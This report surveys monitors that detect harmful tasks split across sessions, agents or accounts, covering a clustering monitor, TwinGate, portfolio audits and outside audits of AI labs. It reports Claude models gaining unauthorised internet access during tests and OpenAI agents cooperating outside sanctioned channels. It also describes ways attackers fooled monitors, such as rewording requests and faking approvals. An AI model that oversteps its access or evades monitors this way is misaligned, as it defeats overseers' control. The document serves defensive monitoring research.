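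With a million earlier transcripts, 10,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a request with every cluster centre takes about 10 million multiplications. Comparing it with every earlier transcript would take a billion. Regrouping all the transcripts from scratch for each new request would take about 10¹⁵, because the work is proportional to dN² for N transcripts with embeddings of length d. In the experiments, the clustering monitor added negligible delay to that of the session-bound judge for about 99% of requests. The other 1% took noticeably longer, mainly because of the second judge.

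### What the clustering monitor caught

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several instances of GPT-5.2, each of which saw only its own subtasks. The weaker model solved none of ten difficult security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the stronger instances' help. It did almost as well when it concealed the purpose from those instances. A monitor limited to single sessions caught nearly every attack divided up within one conversation, but only about 20% of the attacks spread across instances.

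They then mixed such attacks into harmless transcripts from coding and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. At the larger ratio, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
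|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Session-bound | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Session-bound | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Session-bound, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows are the most persuasive. The session-bound monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the clustering monitor to catch 85% of campaigns. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the clustering monitor caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns than the session-bound one, but still missed about a third. Recall counts a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have obtained most of the fragments.

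Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The recall figures in the table don't show this clearly, since the gap is 6 to 12 points at the smaller ratio and 11 at the larger one, and the false-positive rates at the smaller ratio don't match exactly. There is still good reason to expect the advantage to narrow, because as more people use a service, a cluster collects more requests from unrelated users and the attacker's share of the evidence shrinks. A large provider could easily have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so these results probably overstate how well the monitor would do there.

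The clustering monitor also caught campaigns sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile of the time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. But the researchers gave each missed campaign a detection time equal to its full length. Some of the improvement must come from missing fewer campaigns, since the clustering monitor's recall was 85.0%, against 68.3% for the other monitor. Detection after 25 harmful steps would also still be too late for a result with only four components.

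Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities and could see the monitor's scores and clusters. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the second judge. In response, the researchers matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the second judge only the most suspicious items reduced this problem.

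The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same attempt under new accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation didn't improve detection as steadily. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to mislead the second judge with fake approvals and similar text. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the fragments can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

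### TwinGate and traffic without accounts

The clustering monitor can group requests without a linking key, but its second judge uses session labels to tell whether evidence comes from different places. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *TwinGate* that the defender has no reliable information about accounts, sessions or IP addresses. Their system, also called TwinGate, receives only the requests, in the order they arrive.

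Similarity of meaning is a poor guide for linking fragments of one purpose, because they may have nothing obvious in common. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, which are models that turn text into embeddings. One is a standard encoder, left frozen (unchanged), that places requests by their literal meaning. The other is trained to place fragments of the same malicious purpose close together, even when their subjects differ.

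The training method is a form of contrastive learning. For each malicious fragment i in a batch of examples, the encoder tries to reduce

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ ln[exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)].

Here zᵢ is the fragment's embedding, P(i) is the set of other examples in the batch with the same purpose, p runs over that set, and j runs over every example in the batch except i. The product zᵢ·zₚ is higher when two embeddings are closer, and τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes near embeddings from far ones. Suppose a batch contains two harmless requests plus A and B, which serve the same purpose. With τ at 0.1, if A is equally similar to the other three, its loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If training raises its similarity to B to 0.8 and leaves the others at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.002.

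Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so the training pushes them away from malicious fragments but doesn't pull them towards each other. The researchers call the method asymmetric for this reason. When they tried a symmetric version, which also drew harmless requests into clusters, detection became much worse.

The training data also included each complete malicious request, labelled with the same purpose as its fragments. Fragments A and D may seem unrelated to each other, but each has some connection to the complete request, so pulling both towards it brings them closer together. Leaving out the complete requests made the system substantially worse. The test data contained only fragments, since a real attacker would not send the full request.

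When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses the frozen encoder to look for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. This prevents a common harmless question from triggering an alarm just because many people ask it. If nothing matches, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to look for an earlier request that seems to serve the same purpose. It blocks the new request if the two requests' similarity exceeds a threshold and otherwise allows it. It then stores both embeddings and the decision for future comparisons.

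In the A-B-C-D example, TwinGate would allow A because there is nothing earlier to match. It would block B if the trained encoder places B close enough to A. Because a single match is enough, TwinGate doesn't measure how close anyone is to completing a route. Requiring more matches would make it block less readily, but Sun, Li and colleagues found that this lowered recall from 77% with one match to 73% with two and 51% with three. With one match, the first block came on average at position 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. A block at that point is early for a result with six components but may be too late for one that needs only D and E.

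Repeating earlier decisions also has a drawback. If TwinGate has already allowed a common request A, a collector who asks for A in similar words will get it too. Once TwinGate has blocked B for one person, it will also refuse a student who asks for B in nearly the same words.

### How TwinGate performed

Sun, Li and colleagues assembled more than 3.62 million requests. These include about 604,000 separate harmless requests, along with the fragments of about 251,000 harmless purposes and 8,681 malicious ones. The same three language models split both the harmless and malicious purposes into fragments, so TwinGate couldn't succeed just by recognising how a particular model writes them. The researchers kept a malicious example only if its combined answers were harmful and usable. They set aside a tenth of the purposes for testing, including roughly 870 malicious ones, and chose the thresholds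 on separate data.

TwinGate caught more than 76% of the malicious purposes at a false-positive rate below 0.2%. It did only slightly worse on fragments from a splitting model absent from its training data. A monitor that reads a moving window of recent requests had similar recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. That monitor follows a design by Chen, Joshi and colleagues for a single conversation, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. In mixed traffic, most of the requests in its window come from unrelated users.

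In live tests, an automated attacker that could revise its requests succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Its failed attempts stayed in the database, so each one made the next easier to recognise. When the attacker adapted to the defence, its success rate rose to at most 18%, even when it had full knowledge of the trained encoder. Attempts to make TwinGate refuse ordinary users by filling the database with misleading requests had no noticeable effect on false positives.

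The researchers also derive a limit on how many fragments can avoid matching each other. Suppose all fragments that serve one purpose lie within an angle R of its centre in the embedding space, and two fragments must be at least an angle r apart to avoid a match. The number that can fit is then at most

(2R/r)ᵈ,

where d is the number of dimensions in which they can vary. This is reassuring only if the limit is small. With R equal to r and ten dimensions, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a collector may need only four. The experiments are much better evidence for TwinGate than this formula.

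On four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second and made 99% of its decisions in less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter limit than speed. One processor with 40 gigabytes could search up to 6 million stored requests without slowing down, but at 1,000 requests per second it would fill up in 100 minutes. To save space, TwinGate can merge similar entries and drop the ones that have gone longest without a match. In a test with fragments spaced as far apart as possible, this worked almost as well as unlimited storage until the memory could hold only about 15% of all requests. Connecting a fragment from March with one from June would still require storing a substantial share of three months' traffic.

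*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a related design that retrieves requests with a similar underlying aim from other sessions, then classifies the new request together with them. TwinGate skips the classification step, which saves time but means the decision depends on a similarity threshold. A classifier that processes the retrieved requests could detect that two students are asking about the same coursework.

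### Comparing the two results

TwinGate appears to have better recall than the clustering monitor at about a seventh of the false-positive rate. But the experiments measured different things:

| | Clustering monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful material | Agents working on security exercises | Harmful chat requests split into questions |
| Harmless material | Transcripts of coding and web agents | General questions and instructions |
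| Recall | 65.8% of campaigns | Over 76% of purposes |
| False-positive rate | 1.47% of conversations | Under 0.2% of requests |

A conversation contains many requests, and each could cause a false alarm. If harmless conversations have ten requests and each request has an independent 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 2% of such conversations will have at least one request wrongly blocked. That would be slightly worse than the clustering monitor's 1.47%.

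The harmless material also differed in how hard it was to distinguish from attacks. Ordinary coding sessions resemble the subtasks of a cyberattack, whereas TwinGate's harmless requests came from general instruction collections and few are likely to ask for the same component as an attack. In the later *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues included many legitimate users who wanted exactly what the collector wanted. None of the ten policies they tested, including TwinGate's, both stopped the attacks and kept wrongful blocks within their limits.

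Neither experiment used a real research programme. The security exercises have a definite answer that a program can check, and TwinGate's fragments are short questions that a chatbot can answer immediately. Research fragments might include a dataset, a trained model and a laboratory protocol, produced months apart by people in different fields. TwinGate is the more promising design for linking these because it can learn to connect unlike fragments, but it would need examples of restricted research projects already divided into parts, which would be scarce and dangerous to collect.

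A laboratory monitoring its own agents can group related instances more easily than a company that serves the public, because it launches them itself. It can record which lead agent created each instance and check the combined output of each group. It would need clustering mainly for separate projects whose results go to the same people, and for agents that cooperate outside the official channels, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in.

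## Auditing a whole research portfolio

Even when a laboratory knows which agent launched which instance, its separate projects can add up to something that nobody running them intended. A portfolio audit reviews all the projects of a laboratory or research system to determine what they make possible together. It takes place every few months instead of before each answer, so it will often come too late for anyone to withhold the last component. But unlike a live monitor, the auditor can use finished results, purchase records and interviews. The auditor can also search old work for routes that experts have only just noticed.

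No AI company appears to have published a complete audit of this kind. Companies and outside evaluators have tried parts of one, and the rest of the method has to come from fields such as nuclear inspection and biosafety.

### How an audit would work

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every project, including unfunded collaborations and work that agents started themselves.
2. Describe what each project can produce, which may be more than its stated aim.
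3. Compare everything the projects can produce with the known routes to restricted results.
4. Read a sample of the records closely to check the descriptions.
5. Compare the laboratory's total computing time and purchases with what the declared projects account for, and investigate any remainder.

Take the earlier example, in which a restricted result needs either A, B and C or D and E. A laboratory has four projects:

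| Project | Can produce | Components still missing | Declared chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 40,000 |
| 2 | B and D | 1 | 25,000 |
| 3 | Nothing on either route | 2 | 20,000 |
| 4 | E | 1 | 10,000 |
| All four | A, B, D and E | 0 | 95,000 |

Each project would pass review on its own, but projects 2 and 4 together complete the route through D and E. How much this matters depends on who can see both sets of results. If the two teams save their work to the same drive, everyone with access to it already has both. The laboratory can still separate the files or restrict access to one of them, which a public service can't do once a customer has the answers.

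The laboratory's machines recorded 100,000 chip-hours, 5,000 more than the projects declared. The difference could be a mislabelled job, a faulty meter or a project missing from the list, and the auditor has to find out which. This check suits restricted results that need a lot of computing, such as a large trained model. It would miss a design that took a few hundred calls to a language model, because they would use too little computing to notice in the total.

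For results that depend on physical experiments, orders of materials and laboratory bookings may be more useful. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that as AI makes hypotheses very easy to generate, the main limit on research becomes the money, equipment and materials needed to test them. An auditor could then check relatively few experiments instead of a huge number of ideas. The paper proposes infrastructure for allocating these resources among AI scientists and tracking who is accountable for their work. If built, it would give an auditor much of the necessary data.

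Reading a random sample of records works well for finding common problems and badly for rare ones. If ten of a project's 10,000 transcripts reveal an undeclared component, a random sample of 1,000 has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one transcript reveals it, the chance is 10%. Auditors therefore also need targeted searches, which depend on knowing what to look for.

### Acquisition paths in nuclear safeguards

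The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience judging what a collection of permitted activities makes possible. Its inspectors used to focus on the material and facilities each state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting regularly.

The agency now assesses a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Analysts first gather information on the state's nuclear industry from declarations, inspections, satellite images and other sources. They then work out the technically plausible acquisition paths, which are sequences of steps by which the state could obtain material suitable for a nuclear weapon. At each step the state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one or import something secretly. Finally, the analysts estimate how long each path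 would take and use the results to decide what inspectors should look for. They don't consider whether the state wants a weapon.

An estimate of the time needed to get the missing components reflects how hard each one is to get, which a count does not. It also indicates how often to inspect. The IAEA aims to detect diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within about a year if it needs much more processing. If an AI agent could produce the last component in a few days, a quarterly audit would be far too slow to stop it, though the audit could still reveal that the live monitor had the wrong list of routes.

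IAEA inspectors also keep accounts of nuclear material. The opening stock plus additions, minus removals, should equal the closing stock, and inspectors investigate differences too large to be measurement error. An audit of computing time uses similar arithmetic. In both cases, a small percentage error can hide a large loss when the total is large. If a laboratory uses 100 million chip-hours a month and measures them to within 1%, a million hours could go missing without anyone noticing.

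In recent years, the IAEA has concluded annually that all nuclear material in more than 70 states remained in peaceful use. It reaches this conclusion only for states that have accepted broader inspection rights. Outsiders can't easily judge how reliable these conclusions are, since a secret programme that inspectors missed would leave the same clean record. The agency also has an advantage over AI auditors, because every path to a nuclear weapon passes through a few materials that inspectors can weigh and sample, whereas a restricted design can be a text file.

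### The NIH review of 2025

In May 2025, a US executive order directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of research that makes an infectious agent better at spreading and causing disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, therefore had to find such work among the projects it was already funding.

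NIH relied partly on researchers to identify projects that might qualify. Its *Implementation Update* asked grant holders in May to look for them, and a second notice in June made the review compulsory. The review covered unfunded collaborations as well as grants, and NIH refused to consider exceptions for work that met the definition. Grant holders had 13 days to meet the June 30 deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* (2025).

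The University of Michigan gave researchers who believed their work might meet the criteria until June 25 to complete a self-assessment or contact the university's biosafety staff, who would help them decide. This is a quick way to cover a large university, but it depends on researchers recognising the problem in their own work, and someone who supplies one component without having heard of the other has no reason to come forward.

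NIH also searched its own records. Its director's office asked the institute for infectious diseases, NIAID, for every project that could meet the definition. NIAID's staff compiled a list, judged which projects qualified and removed the rest. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that all the projects on it could be paused. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the suspensions affected dozens of pathogen studies.

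Both sides had a reasonable concern. A first search should include doubtful cases, because nobody will look again at a project that has dropped off the list. But if every project on the list loses its funding, including doubtful cases stops a lot of harmless research. An AI laboratory could avoid some of this conflict by keeping the full list, recording why each project came off it, and having someone outside the project decide on each removal. A listed project would get a closer review rather than being halted automatically.

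NIH suspended projects before it had a settled way to clear them. The federal policy that followed in 2026, described in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, gave agencies 90 days to create a single independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. The suspension was to end only once both were in place.

In one announcement, NIH told grant holders to review their "research portfolios". But the test was whether each project met the definition, so the review would have missed two projects that were harmless separately but dangerous together. The review is a useful precedent for making an inventory and handling disputed cases, but not for the third step, comparing projects with one another.

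### Searching the records of AI systems

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, and Clio groups similar summaries, gives each group a general description and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with too few users. In a test on synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

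Clio can therefore reveal coordinated activity if many accounts do similar things. Like the clustering monitor, it is much less suited to connecting dissimilar fragments, because they would fall into different groups. The privacy rule might also remove those groups if they contained requests from only a few people.

Anthropic has since used privacy-preserving analysis on much longer pieces of work. Its study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is enough to describe what people do in general but not what any one person has accumulated across sessions.

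A company auditing its own agents can search their full transcripts. Anthropic did this in 2026 and discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered more transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

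Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

The first search failed because its list of relevant transcripts was incomplete, a gap that was found during preparation for an outside evaluator. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped, and random sampling would have done little better. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any incident.

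The broader search was thorough because internet access leaves recognisable traces in a transcript. A fragment of restricted research may contain nothing as distinctive. An auditor could search for components on known routes, but wouldn't know what to search for on a route that nobody has listed. Claude also did the second-stage review of other Claude models' behaviour, so the result depends partly on how well it detects their misconduct.

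### AI-led research and the reading load

The second step of an audit, describing what a project can produce, is easier when someone knows why the project exists. As AI systems choose more of the research themselves, it becomes less certain that anyone does. Anthropic tried to track this change in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

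Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the distinction between AI that collaborates with people and AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26% estimate, which made it possible to assess far more work than people could read. But if the models consistently overrate or underrate Claude's role, the estimate could be far off even with a very large sample. The rise from February is probably more reliable than the 26% if the raters and their instructions stayed the same.

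A high figure means that much of the portfolio may lack a person who can fully explain its direction, not that Claude is producing anything restricted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests additional measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. It warns that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with governments or outside auditors.

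Reviewers already struggle to keep up with the volume of work. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human code review had become the bottleneck.

The same problem arose in research on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). If each took a day to read, one person would need about three working years. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Such code greatly reduces the work of finding errors, but a correct proof can still be one component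 of a restricted result.

Finding out what the manuscripts make possible together would be a much larger task, because there are about 260,000 ways to choose two of them and 11 billion ways to choose four. An inventory like Magnet's would need only 722 readings, which AI systems could do in a day, but it would cover only the routes already on the list.

### Who may audit

A company that audits itself may overlook problems or have reasons to play them down. Outside review of AI companies' risk reports is recent. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Anthropic's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with an internal review and an independent review by METR. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states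 that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

Outside reviewers can find specific mistakes even when they agree with a company's conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

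Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. It raised the estimated risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR reviewed the part on misalignment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods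 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The pattern recurred in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had publicly said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of its indicators implied 1.97. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible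 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. A portfolio audit would have to answer a harder question about every project.

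The public can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The case for secrecy would be even stronger for a portfolio audit, because its findings could explain how to combine projects into a restricted result. Under its arrangement, METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its conclusions, so readers know how much they are relying on its judgement.

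Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic had called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The check was narrower than a search for undeclared projects, but it would have tried a largely untested idea, that an outsider could reconcile a company's computing records with its stated priorities.

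This episode supports one of the objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. SE Gyges also considers METR too small, and too close to the company because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with them. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. This disclosure and METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic don't give METR a right to records that the company decides to withhold.

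Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. In October, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish. The company plans to embed evaluators from other organisations too, which would make it less dependent on METR's judgement.

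Governments are also beginning to involve outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily committed to the White House to hire them by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before those standards exist. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

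An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety procedures without comparing one project with another. For an audit to cover the whole portfolio, the rules would have to require the company to give the auditor a complete list of projects and access to computing records, and bar it from withdrawing that access before the audit ends.

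## What cumulative monitoring costs

A monitor that judges actions together has to read more, and keep what it reads for longer, than a monitor that judges them separately. It also acts on indirect evidence, so part of the burden falls on researchers who have done nothing wrong.

### Computing and delay

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's own research uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored (running models, as opposed to training them). The figure covers both the probes that run on every token (a word or part of a word) and the more compute-intensive automated investigators they alert, and it varies a lot between workloads. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

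The bill depends largely on how much the monitor reads and how often. Suppose a run has 1,000 messages of 500 tokens each:

| What the monitor does | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| Reads each message once | 0.5 million |
| Reads each message once, and the whole log after 1% of messages | 3 million |
| Rereads a 50-item memory after every message | 24 million |
| Rereads the whole log after every message | 250 million |

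Rereading everything takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) tokens, so a run twice as long takes about four times as many. The occasional full readings in the second row grow at the same rate, and by 10,000 messages they use as many tokens as the 50-item memory, about 250 million. Rare escalation therefore keeps token use low only if the monitor also limits what it reads when it escalates. The clustering monitor does this by showing its second judge only the most suspicious items. In practice the cost gap between the last two rows is narrower, because a server can reuse its work on a log that grows only at the end, and CSTM-Bench found that a memory sorted by suspicion allows less reuse.

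*StepShield* (2026) estimates the cost of a simple form of escalation. Fixed text rules classify 74.2% of an agent's steps at no cost, and a language model judges the rest at $0.0003 each. Monitoring a thousand steps this way costs about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the model judged every step. The saving hardly changes with the share of agents that misbehave, because it depends on how often the rules can't classify ordinary steps. But fragments look like ordinary steps, so a filter that clears ordinary steps with high confidence will tend to clear fragments too, and those fragments won't reach the later stages.

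Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic similarly cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

The light check can still be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads the internal activity of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Because Beam computes this activity anyway, the probe lowered output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed one extra graphics processor. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with the threshold set to flag at most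 5% of harmless validation conversations.

The probe updates its state during a conversation, but each score covers one conversation, so the probe could only be the first stage of a monitor that connects several. Long research runs would also give it many chances to raise a false alert. If each passage of a harmless run had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alert, a run of 1,000 passages would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

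Automated checks can be quick, as the clustering monitor's usually were, but human decisions take longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops an agent that needs a few minutes to produce D. A false alarm that nobody resolves in time will also halt legitimate work.

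### False alarms and reviewers

Suppose a service handles one million harmless conversations and ten campaigns. The error rates measured in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, at its larger ratio of harmless to harmful traffic, would give these results:

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Campaigns caught | False alarms per campaign caught |
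|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 1.47% | 14,700 | 6.6 | 2,200 |
| Session-bound | 1.47% | 14,700 | 5.5 | 2,700 |
| Clustering, more sensitive | 4.30% | 43,000 | 8.5 | 5,100 |
| Session-bound, more sensitive | 9.01% | 90,100 | 8.5 | 10,600 |

Even the clustering monitor raises about 2,200 false alarms for each campaign it catches. Making it more sensitive would catch about two more campaigns and add 28,300 false alarms. These figures are probably optimistic, because there is far more harmless traffic here than in the experiment.

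Now suppose a person needs half an hour to check a flagged conversation and can spend 120 hours a month on such checks. If the million conversations are a month's traffic, the service needs about 61 reviewers. A further automated stage could reduce this greatly. The last column below assumes that it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases:

| | Clustering monitor alone | With a further stage |
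|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 14,700 | 147 |
| Campaigns caught | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| False alarms per campaign caught | 2,200 | 24 |
| Reviewers, one million conversations a month | 61 | 1 |
| Reviewers, one million conversations a day | 1,840 | 19 |

The assumption that the new stage would clear 99% of false alarms is doubtful. The clustering monitor already uses a second language model before it refuses anything, so the 14,700 false alarms are cases that this model got wrong, and another model may well make the same mistakes. If the new stage cleared only 80% of them, the service would need 12 reviewers for a million conversations a month. A stage that used different information, such as the user's employer or the project's stated purpose, would be more likely to help than one that reread the same text.

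OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that the workload for human reviewers can be small. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months, the company's internal monitor covered tens of millions of runs and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which is roughly seven a day and at most one per 10,000 runs. But this monitor looked for misconduct by the company's own agents, a narrower task than finding fragments in strangers' requests, and the alert count doesn't measure how many cases it missed. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 unmonitored runs in every ten million.

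Reviewers can lose concentration when almost every case is harmless. With 2,200 false alarms per campaign, someone who checks 240 cases a month would see a real campaign about once every nine months. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout and analysts routinely miss critical signals among the false ones. The recall of the whole system could therefore be well below that of the software. A further filtering stage could improve the system's recall even though it discards a few real cases.

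### Keeping the evidence

To connect A in March with D in June, a monitor needs a record from March. According to OpenAI's data guide for developers, the company normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. If a collector obtained four components at intervals of 20 days, a 30-day log would never contain more than two of them. The laboratory could keep an inventory of zeros and ones after deleting the text, but it would then have no way to recheck a disputed mark.

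Some customers will not accept even 30 days of retention. Many companies that handle health records or unpublished research are promised zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, which makes them equivalent to step-level approval for detecting composition.

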